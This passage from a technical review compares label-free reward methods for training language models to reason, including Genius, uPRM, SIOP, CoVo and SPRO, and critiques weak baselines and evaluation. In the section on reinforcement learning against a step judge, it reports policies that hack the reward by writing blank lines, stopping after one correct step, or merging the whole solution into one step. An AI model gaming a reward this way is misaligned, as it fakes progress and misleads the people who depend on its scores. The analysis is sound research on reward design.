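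ACO responds to sudden changes in confidence, so it does not respond when a model is steadily confident in a wrong approach. Xu and colleagues used clustering in φ-Decoding to guard against this, but Genius scores the futures by likelihood alone. Its pair-building procedure therefore cannot use the agreement on the correct £66 in the coat example.

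## How much does Genius improve reasoning, and how firm are the numbers?

Training with Genius raised the average score of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct by about seven points across seven reasoning tests, more than any other method in the comparison. However, the untrained model scored well below what other evaluators get from the same weights, so some of the gain may come from better-formatted or less random answers rather than better reasoning.

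### Results on the seven tests

Xu and colleagues tested two versions of the model, one trained on Magpie prompts and the other on OpenHermes prompts. The seven tests cover mathematics (GSM8K and MATH), science (GPQA and ARC-Challenge), logical reading (ReClor and LogiQA) and yes/no questions that take several unstated steps to answer (StrategyQA).

Two of the rival methods use the written responses that come with the datasets. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate them, and SPIN trains it to prefer them to its own. The other methods use only the prompts. Chain of hindsight (CoH), for example, prompts the model for a good and a bad response and trains it on the pair.

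| Method | Uses dataset responses | Average, Magpie (%) | Average, OpenHermes (%) |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Untrained model | – | 49.65 | 49.65 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Yes | 49.54 | 42.95 |
| SPIN | Yes | 55.59 | 48.14 |
| STaR, without an answer key | No | 43.63 | 42.03 |
| CoH | No | 54.45 | 54.26 |
| Self-Rewarding | No | 54.42 | 54.15 |
| ScPO | No | 52.12 | 52.51 |
| Genius | No | 57.08 | 56.90 |

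Genius beat the best other label-free method by 2.6 points on both sets of prompts. SPIN, which trains on the dataset's responses, came closer on Magpie but fell below the untrained model on OpenHermes, so using those responses did not reliably help. ScPO was at a disadvantage because it normally relies on voting over final answers, which many general prompts don't have. Xu and colleagues clustered similar responses instead.

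The gain over the untrained model is too large to be sampling noise. If the test questions are independent, the standard error is about 0.6 points for each seven-test average and about 0.8 points for the difference between two averages. The 1.5-point lead over SPIN on Magpie is less certain. These standard errors also leave out variation between training runs, because Xu and colleagues report only one result per method.

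The training prompts had little in common with the tests. The average similarity between Magpie prompts and GSM8K questions, measured with a sentence-embedding model, was 0.13, compared with 0.40 among the GSM8K questions themselves. Most of the gain must therefore have come from training on prompts quite different from the test questions, although a low average doesn't rule out a few near-copies.

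Gains were smaller on the Qwen2.5 instruction-tuned models, at 3.5 points for the 3-billion-parameter version and 2.2 for the 7-billion one. Xu and colleagues suggest that Qwen's thorough earlier training left less room for improvement. Some competing methods made these models worse.

On the AIME 2024 competition, both Llama and Qwen2.5 7B gained 6.67 points, which is two more correct answers out of 30.

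Training did little harm to performance on general tests. Scores rose by about one point on the knowledge test MMLU and about two on the programming test MBPP. The largest reported gain on a general test is doubtful. On Arena-Hard, which compares a model's responses with those of a fixed opponent, both trained versions rose from 30.31 to exactly 50.00. Two separately trained models are unlikely to tie that precisely, and a model would also score 50% against itself, so an evaluation error seems more likely.

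### Which parts of the method mattered

Xu and colleagues changed one part of Genius at a time and trained again.

| Version | Average, Magpie (%) | Average, OpenHermes (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Full method | 57.08 | 56.90 |
| Without look-ahead | 53.91 | 53.65 |
| Greedy selection instead of random draws | 52.98 | 53.80 |
| DPO loss | 55.51 | 55.73 |
| ROPO loss | 55.30 | 55.25 |
| IPO loss | 52.31 | 52.20 |
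| SimPO loss | 50.42 | 50.87 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 44.63 | 49.70 |

Without look-ahead, Genius rates each step by the model's confidence in the step itself. This lowered scores by about 3.2 points, but more than half of the gain remained. When training on Magpie, look-ahead added 6.7 points on GSM8K and 0.2 on GPQA. When training on OpenHermes, it added 5.4 points on GPQA and nothing on ReClor. GPQA has only 448 questions, so differences of a few points there could easily be chance.

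The greedy version keeps the two highest-scoring candidates as beams and uses the lowest-scoring one as the loser. Choosing the loser this way should produce fewer wrong labels than drawing it at random, yet the greedy version scored three to four points lower than the full method. Variety in the training pairs may matter more than correct labels. But this ablation changes both the search and the choice of loser, so it can't show which caused the drop.

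Among the better losses, the choice made a modest difference. The calibrated loss, ACO, beat DPO by 1.6 points on Magpie and 1.2 on OpenHermes, and DPO alone achieved about 80% of the full gain. Both differences favor ACO, but each is less than two standard errors. The paper's formula can reduce the weight of the losing response, but the published code never does, so it is unclear which version produced the extra points.

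IPO and SimPO, two other preference losses, did worse. Xu and colleagues give a single learning rate for all their training, so these losses might have done better with settings tuned for them. Supervised fine-tuning on the same generated data did not improve the model on OpenHermes and made it five points worse on Magpie. Imitating likely responses was not enough, and the model seems to have needed the contrast with rejected ones.

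Xu and colleagues also describe a "post-training scaling law" because the average score was still rising as training continued. Their curves follow individual training runs rather than comparing models trained on different amounts of data. Genius also builds its pairs only once, so the curves can't show what would happen if the trained model generated and scored a new set.

### A low starting point

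*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical report, gives scores for the same untrained model on several of these tests.

| Test | Untrained, Xu et al. (%) | Genius, Magpie (%) | Genius, OpenHermes (%) | Untrained, Meta (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GSM8K | 70.28 | 78.32 | 75.82 | 84.5 |
| MATH | 30.52 | 34.64 | 34.42 | 51.9 |
| ARC-Challenge | 78.33 | 84.04 | 83.19 | 83.4 |
| GPQA | 26.56 | 30.35 | 34.82 | 32.8 |
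| MMLU-Pro | 48.62 | 48.44 | 49.19 | 48.3 |

Even after training on Magpie, the model scores six points below Meta's result for the untrained model on GSM8K and 17 points below it on MATH. On ARC-Challenge and GPQA, training roughly closes the gap with Meta's results. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU that is not one of the seven reasoning tests, the untrained model already matched Meta's score and training made almost no difference. Genius therefore helped only where the untrained model scored below Meta's result. Another explanation for the MMLU-Pro result is that the test depends more on knowledge, which a model can't acquire from its own output.

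The two sets of scores come from different prompts. Meta showed the model eight worked examples for GSM8K and none for MATH, while Xu and colleagues used four for GSM8K and eight for MATH. Such choices can change scores as much as the training did. In *GSM8K Evaluation Result*, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, the user tanliboy reported 77.0% on GSM8K with five examples. Another user reached 82.3% with the model's own chat format and 85.4% with eight examples and a prompt in Meta's style. These scores span 8.4 points, slightly more than Genius's gain of 8.0 on the same test.

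Low baselines are common for this model, so the one in *Genius* need not reflect an unusual mistake. The *Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct* page in the documentation for vLLM, a program that runs language models, lists 72.9% on GSM8K. The evaluation company Vals AI measured 44.4% with a compressed version of the model on MATH-500, a sample of 500 MATH problems. The φ-Decoding paper gives 31.0% for the same test.

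The StrategyQA score rose from 58.91% to 72.53%, which accounts for about two of the 7.4 points gained on Magpie. Random guessing on yes/no questions gives about 50%, but STaR scored 19.34% after training on OpenHermes, so the scoring program must have failed to find an answer in many of STaR's responses. If the answers it did find were right half the time, about 61% of the responses had no readable answer.

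A milder version of this problem could have lowered the untrained model's score. If 19% of its responses were unreadable and it answered the rest as accurately as the trained model, it would score 58.9%, and the whole gain on StrategyQA would come from better formatting. *Genius* doesn't report how many responses were unreadable, so this is only a possibility.

Three competing methods also gained between 10 and 12 points on StrategyQA with the Magpie prompts, so most of Genius's gain there doesn't depend on look-ahead. Without StrategyQA, Genius's average gain falls to 6.4 points, but its lead over the other methods hardly changes.

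*The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) describes a related distortion called attempt inflation, in which training makes a model answer confidently where it previously abstained. On a multiple-choice test, some of those answers will be right by luck.

Xu and colleagues sampled the test answers at a temperature of 1.0, which can lower the score of a model that usually prefers the right token. For example, if the model has a 0.1% chance at each token of making a mistake that ruins the answer, 82% of its 200-token solutions will contain no such mistake. At a temperature of 0.6, the chance falls to about 0.001% per token, and 99.8% of solutions will contain none.

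Training a model on its own likely responses can have a similar effect, because it makes those responses even more likely. The model might then behave at a temperature of 1.0 much as it did at a lower temperature before training. This would benefit anyone who samples at 1.0, but they could get the same benefit without training by lowering the temperature.

The baseline scores complicate this explanation. The φ-Decoding paper reports a generation temperature of 0.6, yet four of its scores for the untrained model are identical to those in *Genius*, so one paper probably reused the other's numbers. If those scores were measured at 0.6, the untrained model had the more favourable setting, and temperature can't explain Genius's gain.

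φ-Decoding, which uses search instead of training, reached 86.58% on GSM8K with the untrained model, compared with 78.32% for the model trained on Magpie. The untrained model therefore already had the ability to solve many more of these problems. Training produced about half as large a gain on this test, but the trained model answers with the normal amount of computation, whereas φ-Decoding used about 48 times as much on average.

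Training also takes a lot of computation, but only once. For Magpie, the model had to write 800,000 simulated futures. If each takes about as much computation as an ordinary answer, φ-Decoding would use the same extra computation to answer roughly 17,000 questions. Training therefore uses less if the model will answer many more questions than that. Given Meta's 84.5%, however, a better prompt might come close to φ-Decoding's accuracy with almost no extra computation.

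### The same problem in other papers

Much recent work on training language models to reason relies on weak baselines. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu audited seven widely shared reinforcement learning papers, three of which used the model's own confidence as a reward. They compared each paper's reported score for the model before reinforcement learning with an official or standardised score. Most of the reported scores were so low that the real improvement was unclear. In several papers, the trained model scored lower than the original model did when tested properly.

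Their first case is *Spurious Rewards*, which reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 28.8 points on MATH-500 with correct rewards, 26.5 with majority voting, 21.4 with random rewards and 16.4 with rewards for answer format alone. The paper's baseline was about 49%, but a standardised test of the same model gave 64.3%. Against that higher baseline, the gain is about 11 points with majority voting and about one with the format reward.

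This comparison may understate the gains, because a better test setup could also raise the trained model's score. When a reader objected to this, the auditors agreed that it would be better to test both models in the same setup, but said that, as far as they knew, the papers hadn't released their trained models. The audit therefore shows that the reported gains are unreliable, but it doesn't establish the true gains.

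The 64.3% figure comes from *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025), by Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, including Prabhu. They tested nine models with 20 random seeds each and found that scores on small tests such as AIME 2024 typically had a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points between runs. Changing the hardware moved some AIME scores by as much as 8 points. Genius's gain of 6.67 points is within these ranges, and although it appeared in two models, a single run of each is weak evidence.

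Hochlehnert and colleagues retested published models under the same conditions, averaging ten runs on the small tests. Most were trained by reinforcement learning with known answers. Among the models built on the 1.5-billion-parameter R1-Distill, only DeepScaleR clearly improved on it across the tests. Open-RS, whose developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points, showed no significant improvement.

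Training did help models that had not yet been instruction-tuned. One method, Oat-Zero, raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 64.3% to 79.4% on MATH-500, but Qwen's own instruction-tuned version scored 82.9%. In the retests, Qwen2.5-Math-7B also scored 20.7% on AIME 2024 without further training, well above the 12.9% used as the starting score for test-time reinforcement learning. That method's final score of 40.2% would still be a large improvement over 20.7%.

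In the same study, higher temperatures tended to give the best accuracy but less stable results. Those models were trained for long reasoning, though, and the program removed the least likely tokens before sampling, which prevents many of the slips in the 200-token example.

### Label-free rewards on the same Llama model

*Mirage or Method* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared rewards based on correct answers with label-free rewards on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the model used for Genius, and on Qwen2.5 7B without instruction tuning. Junxian He worked on both this paper and Genius. One label-free method rewarded majority answers, and the other, entropy minimisation, trained the model to be less random. The table shows accuracy on MATH-500 and on SynLogic, a set of synthetic logic puzzles.

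| Training signal | Llama, MATH-500 (%) | Llama, SynLogic (%) | Qwen, MATH-500 (%) | Qwen, SynLogic (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 32.5 | 0.8 | 40.8 | 1.5 |
| Correct answers | 38.6 | 21.0 | 71.0 | 42.6 |
| Majority vote | 37.7 | 1.5 | 69.4 | 2.8 |
| Entropy minimisation | 38.3 | 0.8 | 70.8 | 1.5 |
| Random reward | 26.8 | 0.0 | 57.5 | 10.2 |

Training Llama to be less random raised its accuracy on mathematics by 5.8 points, almost as much as the 6.1 points it gained by learning from correct answers. Genius raised the same model's score on the full MATH set by 4.1 points. The training prompts differed, so the two methods can't be ranked, but a gain of this size doesn't require look-ahead or step scores.

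On the logic puzzles, only correct answers helped Llama, and the label-free rewards achieved almost nothing. Wu and colleagues explain this by how well the model can already do a task, which they measure with pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. If $c$ of $n$ sampled solutions to a problem are correct, the estimate is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

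If 2 of 16 solutions are correct, pass@1 is 12.5% and pass@4 is 45%. Even a crude reward can make good solutions more frequent when pass@k is high, but if the model almost never succeeds, its votes and confidence contain little information about the right answer.

Llama's mathematics results fit this account less well. Wu and colleagues class mathematics as a weak area for Llama, but both label-free rewards helped there.

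Gains from weak rewards may also come from memorised test questions, a possibility that *Reasoning or Memorization* examines. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 question, Qwen exactly reproduced the rest 21% of the time and Llama 4%. Wu and colleagues doubt that memorisation is the main cause, because random rewards also helped both models on a set of problems with invented operations, which neither had memorised. Memorisation is even less likely to explain Genius's gains, because Genius used a Llama model and general prompts.

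The study's own baseline is also low. It reports 40.8% for the untrained Qwen model on MATH-500, while Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.6% for the same model. Against the higher baseline, the gain from correct answers falls from 30 points to about six, and the random reward's 17-point gain becomes a seven-point loss. A low baseline is a weaker explanation for the SynLogic results, because both models learned to solve many more puzzles from correct answers in the same setup.

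### Controls that would settle the question

An evaluator could resolve some of these doubts without new training, because Xu and colleagues released their trained models in May 2025. The evaluator could test the trained and untrained models with the same prompts, including Meta's, and at several temperatures. Each test would need repeated runs, at least ten for AIME, and a separate count of unreadable answers.

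If the gain disappears at low sampling temperatures, training mainly made the model less random. If it disappears with a better prompt, training mainly taught the model to handle the test format. A gain that remains after both changes would be much stronger evidence of better reasoning. Comparing pass@k at a large $k$ would then show whether the trained model can solve problems that the untrained one misses even after many attempts.

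Testing the foresight scores requires new training runs. The simplest control would keep the same generated responses but choose the winner of each pair at random. If a model trained this way improved as much as one trained with Genius, the scores would have contributed nothing. A second control would apply entropy minimisation to the same prompts with a similar amount of computation. To isolate the effect of the calibrated loss, researchers would have to train with DPO and with both versions of the ACO weight, using several seeds for each.

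As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published these comparisons or an independent replication of Genius. The closest follow-up, Martingale Foresight Sampling, develops the look-ahead search for use at answer time but doesn't train the model on the results.

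## Can a model be trained as its own step judge?

Genius rates a step by how predictable the rest of the solution is to the model that wrote it. A more direct approach is to ask a model whether the step is correct. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan et al., 2026) uses a model's answers to that question to train uPRM, a process reward model (PRM), without step labels or reference answers. Two other label-free methods are based on how a solution's steps change the probabilities of possible final answers.

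### Locating the first error

A supervised PRM learns from solutions in which a person has marked the first wrong step. Gadetsky and colleagues replaced this mark with a plausibility score. Let $j$ be the position of the first error in a solution with $T$ steps, with $j = T+1$ if there is no error. To score a candidate position, a program inserts a plus sign after every step before $j$ and a minus sign after step $j$. It then feeds the marked text to Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, with instructions to judge each step using only one of these two signs. The score adds up the log-probabilities of the inserted signs:

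$$S(j) = \sum_{t<j} \log p_t^{+} + \log p_j^{-}$$

Here $p_t^{+}$ and $p_t^{-}$ are the probabilities of the two signs after step $t$, rescaled to sum to 1. The last term drops out when $j = T+1$.

Suppose a three-step solution to the earlier coat problem correctly reduces the price to £60, wrongly takes 10% tax on the original £80, and adds the two to get £68. If the model gives the plus sign probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.7 after the three steps, the scores are:

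| First error | Product of probabilities | Score |
|---|---:|---:|
| Step 1 | 0.1 = 0.100 | −2.30 |
| Step 2 | 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.540 | −0.62 |
| Step 3 | 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.108 | −2.23 |
| None | 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.252 | −1.38 |

The products sum to 1, so they form a probability distribution over error positions. Picking the most probable position gives a judge that needs no training, which Gadetsky and colleagues used as their baseline.

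### Scoring several solutions together

To get better judgements, they joined about 13 marked solutions into one text and averaged the scores. Each solution and its signs then serve as a worked example for the next. Sensible signs on the early solutions make sensible signs on the later ones more probable, so signs that fit together get a higher joint score.

This also creates a shortcut, because language models tend to continue patterns. If every earlier solution has a minus sign after its first step, the model predicts another one in the next solution, whether or not that step is correct. The joint score became misleadingly high when every solution was labelled wrong at step 1 or every solution was labelled free of errors.

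The correction penalises batches in which too many labels sit at these two extremes. Each solution gets a weight $W_n = 1 + \log\sqrt{T_n+1}$, and the joint score changes by

$$-\frac{1}{N}\max\Big(0,\; \sum_{n:\, j_n \in \{1,\, T_n+1\}} W_n - 0.75\sum_{n} W_n\Big)$$

For 13 solutions of six steps each, the penalty starts when ten solutions have extreme labels. If all 13 have them, the average score falls by 0.49.

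The correction assumes that a sizeable share of solutions go wrong after the first step. "No error" is the right label for every correct solution, so on an easy problem set where 90% of solutions are correct, the correction would penalise the true labelling. Gadetsky and colleagues tried other thresholds and found no significant difference, but only on the solutions they trained on. These came from PRM800K, a mathematics dataset whose human labels they did not use in training.

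### Turning the score into a trained judge

uPRM consists of the same 14-billion-parameter model with a small set of added weights and an output layer that estimates whether each step is correct. These estimates imply a distribution $p_\theta(j \mid \tau_n)$ over the first error in solution $\tau_n$. Training samples positions from it and maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{j_n \sim p_\theta}\big[S(j_1, \dots, j_N)\big] + \frac{\gamma}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} H\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid \tau_n)\big)$$

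where $S$ is the corrected joint score and $H$ is entropy. The entropy term keeps the judge from becoming certain too early. At $\gamma = 1$, entropy fell almost to zero within 400 updates while the joint score rose to its highest level. At $\gamma = 9$, the distribution stayed nearly uniform. Gadetsky and colleagues chose 3 by watching the training curves, which requires no labels.

If the program scored each solution separately, the best distribution would be $p(j) \propto \exp(S(j)/\gamma)$. At $\gamma = 1$ this distribution matches the untrained judge's. At $\gamma = 3$ it is flatter, and the probability of an error at step 2 in the example falls from 0.54 to 0.34, but step 2 remains the most likely position. Training on separate scores could therefore improve the judge's choices only by smoothing out inconsistencies between similar solutions, and any further improvement has to come from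 scoring solutions jointly.

Joint scoring is necessary only during training. After training, uPRM scores one solution at a time, like any other PRM. Training took about 5.5 hours on eight H200 GPUs, compared with 4.25 hours for a supervised version trained on the same solutions with their human labels.

### How often it finds the error

ProcessBench tests whether a judge can find the first wrong step in a solution or recognise that there isn't one. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of the judge's accuracies on flawed and correct solutions.

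| Problems | Untrained judge, F1 | uPRM, F1 | uPRM, flawed solutions (%) | uPRM, correct solutions (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GSM8K | 49.8 | 58.3 | 44 | 89 |
| MATH | 42.8 | 52.6 | 41 | 72 |
| OlympiadBench | 29.4 | 42.7 | 35 | 55 |
| Omni-MATH | 26.6 | 39.8 | 34 | 48 |

The gains are largest on the two hardest sets. Even so, on Omni-MATH uPRM locates the first error in only about a third of flawed solutions and wrongly reports an error in about half of the correct ones. Gadetsky and colleagues credit the improvement to joint scoring, but uPRM was also trained, while the baseline judge was not. Training a PRM on separately scored solutions would show how much joint scoring and training each contributed.

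Both judges have to give a verdict without writing out any reasoning, which severely handicaps them. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) reports an average F1 of 63.8 for an untrained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, compared with 48.4 for uPRM. The smaller model often checks the steps in writing before giving its verdict. It is also newer, so written reasoning may not explain the whole difference. Still, anyone who wants a label-free judge today could start from a much better one.

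Fan and colleagues then trained a judge with outcome labels. The judge writes its reasoning, labels each step and predicts whether the whole solution is correct. The reward depends only on this last prediction. Training on 3,200 labelled solutions raised the F1 of Qwen3-4B-Thinking from 60.3 to 85.2, so a fairly small number of outcome labels can greatly improve step judgements.

uPRM looks better when it has to choose between finished answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct wrote eight solutions to each problem in three test sets, and each PRM picked one. uPRM's choices were correct 60.1% of the time on average, and its supervised twin's 60.0%. However, all ten PRMs in the comparison scored between 60.0% and 60.8%, although a perfect selector would have reached 69.1%. Two of these PRMs also appear in Fan and colleagues' tests, where one has a ProcessBench F1 of 26.6 and the other 56.5. Their best-of-eight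 scores are 60.0% and 60.4%. A tie on this test is therefore poor evidence that two PRMs judge steps equally well.

With 256 answers per problem, the best search method using uPRM beat a majority vote by 6.9 points for Llama 3.2 1B. The vote was much harder to beat for larger models.

### When a policy trains against the judge

Reinforcement learning is a tougher test, because the policy can learn to write whatever the judge overrates. Gadetsky and colleagues trained three Qwen2.5 policies on harder problems from MATH, with three runs for each combination of policy and reward. When a PRM supplied the reward, a response's total reward was approximately its lowest step score. The table shows average accuracy on MATH-500, Minerva Math and OlympiadBench.

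| Policy | Reward for correct answers (%) | Supervised twin (%) | uPRM (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 43.2 | 45.8* | 47.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 52.6 | Hacked too early to test | 54.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.7 | Hacked too early to test | 48.6* |

\* Policy saved before reward hacking in at least one run.

The supervised twin failed within 50 iterations on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and after several hundred on the 1.5-billion-parameter model. With uPRM, both policies completed all 532 iterations with no sign of hacking. Qwen2.5-7B hacked both judges, the twin at around iteration 30 and uPRM at around iteration 100. Qwen2.5-7B's score with uPRM therefore depends on someone noticing the failure and going back to an earlier version.

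Policies trained with the twin learned to hack the reward by writing almost nothing, often just blank lines, which earned about 0.65. With uPRM, Qwen2.5-7B instead learned to write one correct step and stop. When asked for the sum of the solutions to $|2n-7| = 3$, it wrote that $2n-7$ could be 3 or −3 and ended there, for a reward of 0.99.

uPRM's verdict on that step is right, since it contains no mistake. The reward fails because being free of errors is different from making progress. A correct restatement of the problem barely changes the chance of reaching the answer, so it has an advantage near zero in the sense used earlier, yet it gets full marks from a judge of correctness. When the lowest step score determines the reward, every further step is also a chance to lose points. Even a perfect judge of individual steps would have this weakness.

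To find out why uPRM resisted the blank-response hack, Gadetsky and colleagues trained another PRM on uPRM's labels with supervised learning. The policy again avoided blank responses, so the labels seem to matter more than the training procedure. This time it hacked the reward by putting its entire solution into one long step, so the judge gave only one score for the whole response. Adding a check of the final answer on 10% of the problems did not reliably delay hacking, and the smallest policy hacked the supervised PRM earlier with the check than without it.

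uPRM is label-free, but these experiments are not self-rewarding in the strict sense. The judge learns from its own base model's probabilities, but it is a separate 14-billion-parameter model that scores policies of half its size or less, and it stays fixed while they train. Some of the advantage over answer-based rewards may therefore come from the larger model's knowledge. Gadetsky and colleagues also note that joint scoring needs a base model with a long context and reasonably good judgement, so a small policy might not be able to play both roles.

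### Credit for moving towards an answer

*Self-Induced Outcome Potential* (SIOP; Hu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) scores steps by their effect on the model's own distribution of final answers. They designed the method for search agents, which answer a question over several turns. In each turn, the model reasons, sends a query to a search engine and reads the results.

The policy makes four attempts at each question. A separate language model, which estimates whether one text implies another, groups answers that imply each other. If $m(c)$ is the share of attempts that end in answer group $c$, the group's weight is

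$$q(c) \propto m(c)\,\exp\big(\eta\, E(c)\big)$$

where $E(c)$, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly the search results support the answer. For an attempt that ends in group $c$, the reward for turn $t$ is

$$u_t = q(c)\,\big[\log p_t(c) - \log p_{t-1}(c)\big]$$

Here $p_t(c)$ is the probability the model gives to the answer after turn $t$, averaged over up to three wordings. A turn earns a positive reward if it makes the attempt's eventual answer more likely. The intermediate terms cancel over a whole attempt, so a detour that lowers the probability and then restores it adds nothing to the total reward. The final bonus is proportional to $q(c)$, so answers with more weight earn more.

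If the correct answer were known and had all the weight, $u_t$ would be the change in its log-probability. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (Lee, Hong and Lee, 2026) scores mathematics steps in a similar way, using known answers and subtracting the average change for several wrong ones. Its labelling took 84% less time than a rollout-based method and generated 98% fewer tokens, and PRMs trained on the labels were better at judging steps. Changes in answer probability can therefore provide a useful signal with little computation when the target answer is right, but SIOP has to guess that answer.

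The evidence term is meant to protect against a wrong majority. Hu and colleagues prove that a minority answer overtakes the majority only if

$$E(c_{\text{min}}) - E(c_{\text{maj}}) > \frac{1}{\eta}\log\frac{m(c_{\text{maj}})}{m(c_{\text{min}})}$$

The experiments used $\eta = 1$ and four attempts. If two attempts agree on a wrong answer and one finds the right one, the right answer gets the larger weight only if the evidence gap exceeds $\log 2 = 0.69$. If the split is three to one, the gap has to exceed $\log 3 = 1.10$, which is impossible because $E$ can't be greater than 1, so the wrong answer keeps the larger weight however clearly the documents contradict it.

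In one of the paper's own examples, the turn-by-turn rewards gave little credit to the two searches that found the answer. The question asks for the birthday of Zeinab Jammeh's husband. The first search revealed who he was but also returned the biography of an unrelated chemist. The probability of the correct date fell from 0.147 to 0.019, for a reward of −1.45. The second search found the date and received only +0.20. The last turn, in which the model wrote the answer, received +2.79, presumably because the date was already in the text and easy to predict again. SIOP adds later rewards to earlier turns, so both searches still have positive totals before normalisation.

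Qwen3-4B trained with SIOP averaged 36.0% exact-match accuracy across seven question-answering tests, compared with 35.3% when rewarded for agreement in meaning, 34.4% with majority-vote rewards, and 37.1% with GRPO using correct answers. For Qwen3-8B, SIOP and GRPO with correct answers both reached 38.8%, about a point above the other label-free methods. SIOP's leads over those methods are small, and the tables give only one result per method.

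The ablations are better evidence for turn-level credit. Removing the turn rewards lowered the 4-billion-parameter model's average by 1.4 points. Accuracy fell from 36.7% to 30.7% on 2WikiMultiHopQA, whose questions require several facts, but rose on two tests of single facts. The method therefore seems to help when the order of searches matters. Each training step was 23% slower than with GRPO.

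### Agreement between a solution's steps and its answer

CoVo, the method in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025), applies answer probabilities to ordinary written solutions. It samples several solutions to a problem and collects the distinct final answers. At the bare prompt and at each point between steps, it checks which of these answers has the highest average log-probability per token under the model. On MATH and MMLU, a solution's own answer tended to rank first earlier and more steadily when the solution was correct.

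Two numbers summarise this pattern. Consistency, $C$, is the share of points at which the solution's own answer is the most likely one. Volatility, $V$, is the position of the last point at which another answer leads, as a fraction of the total. If a solution has ten points, numbered 0 to 9, and its own answer trails at points 0, 1 and 4, then $C = 0.7$ and $V = 0.4$. The $G$ solutions that share a final answer all receive the same reward:

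$$r = \frac{1}{G}\,\Big\|\sum_{i=1}^{G} C_i\,(\cos V_i,\ \sin V_i)\Big\|$$

So although CoVo examines intermediate points, this reward ranks final answers and doesn't single out good or bad steps.

The reward doesn't necessarily fall as volatility rises, although the paper states that it does. For a solution with a unique answer, the length of the vector is $C$, whatever the value of $V$. The same is true on average if every solution in the group has the same volatility, even a high one. The reward formula penalises only differences in volatility within a group. Since $V$ lies between 0 and 1, this penalty can't exceed 12%, so CoVo in effect rewards consistency.

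A second reward, the curiosity bonus, favours steps that the model finds less likely, the opposite of what a foresight score does. It is meant to keep the solutions varied, because CoVo has nothing to compare once they all reach the same answer.

On MATH-500, CoVo brought Llama 3.2 3B to 51.2%, compared with 51.0% for majority-vote rewards and 51.8% for GRPO with correct answers. For Qwen2.5 3B, the scores were 68.2%, 67.8% and 67.4%, respectively. CoVo's average lead over majority-vote rewards across all seven benchmarks was 0.3 points for Llama and 0.6 for Qwen, and more than half of the Qwen lead comes from one extra correct answer on a 40-question test. The intermediate points may contain useful information, but these results don't show that it adds much to a majority vote.

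Zhang and colleagues point out that a policy could defeat majority voting by answering 0 to every problem. CoVo has a different weakness, because a solution that states its answer in the first line and then justifies it would score well on consistency. An unintentional error could have the same effect. In the coat example, wrongly treating the discount as a net 15% points to £68 from the first step onwards.

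### Implicit rewards still need outcome labels

Some methods produce step rewards without step labels but still need labels for final answers. For an implicit process reward, researchers train a second language model on solutions whose final answers are marked right or wrong, so that its log-probability ratio to a reference model predicts whether a solution is right. Each token's contribution to the ratio then serves as that token's reward.

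Outcome labels do not ensure good step scores either. Fan and colleagues trained an implicit PRM from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, and it reached an average ProcessBench F1 of 26.7 with 3,200 labelled solutions and 41.5 with 197,000. Without this training, Qwen3-4B-Instruct scored 63.8 as a judge.

Wu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Guided Process Reward Optimization with Redefined Step-wise Advantage for Process Reinforcement Learning* (SPRO), remove the second model and compute the ratio from the policy itself:

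$$\tilde R_t = \beta\sum_{i \leq t} \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

The step advantage is $\tilde R_t$ minus its average at the same position over other responses to the same prompt. The algorithm also takes an outcome verifier as input and adds the usual GRPO advantage for correct answers, although the abstract describes process rewards derived "intrinsically from the policy model itself".

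SPRO couldn't work without the outcome reward. Before the first update, every $\tilde R_t$ is zero, so only the outcome reward can move the policy. After that, the ratio is higher for tokens that earlier updates made more likely, whether or not those updates were right. The theoretical argument for SPRO is that any language model is the optimal policy for some reward. This is true even of bad models, so it doesn't connect the reward to correctness.

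The ratio can also destabilise training. In an ablation that used plain log-ratios and normalised them all together, accuracy dropped from 35.6% at step 120 to 11.4% at step 160. With accumulated ratios compared at matching positions, training stayed stable and accuracy reached 39.9% at step 596.

### Assumptions, costs and weak points

The signals differ in how much outside information they use and in what can fool them.

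| Signal | Outside information | Main assumption | Extra cost | What can fool it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foresight score | None | Predictable continuations are correct | A simulated future for every candidate step | Fluent mistakes and repetition |
| uPRM | A larger judge model | The judge recognises errors | 44 processor-hours of training, then one reading per response | Correct openings that stop early |
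| SIOP | An entailment model and search results | Common, well-supported answers are right | 23% more time per training step | Shared mistakes and misleading documents |
| CoVo | None | Correct solutions favour their answer early | The probability of every answer at every point | Early commitment to a wrong answer |
| SPRO | Checks of final answers | Tokens that training has favoured are good | Very little | Earlier updates in the wrong direction |

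Zhang's survey of credit assignment treats judges, process reward models (PRMs) and policy ratios as proxies until they are calibrated against real continuations or interventions. uPRM comes closest to this check because ProcessBench compares its verdicts with human labels, but those labels measure correctness rather than the chance of success. The evidence for SIOP and CoVo is less direct, since it comes mainly from final accuracy.

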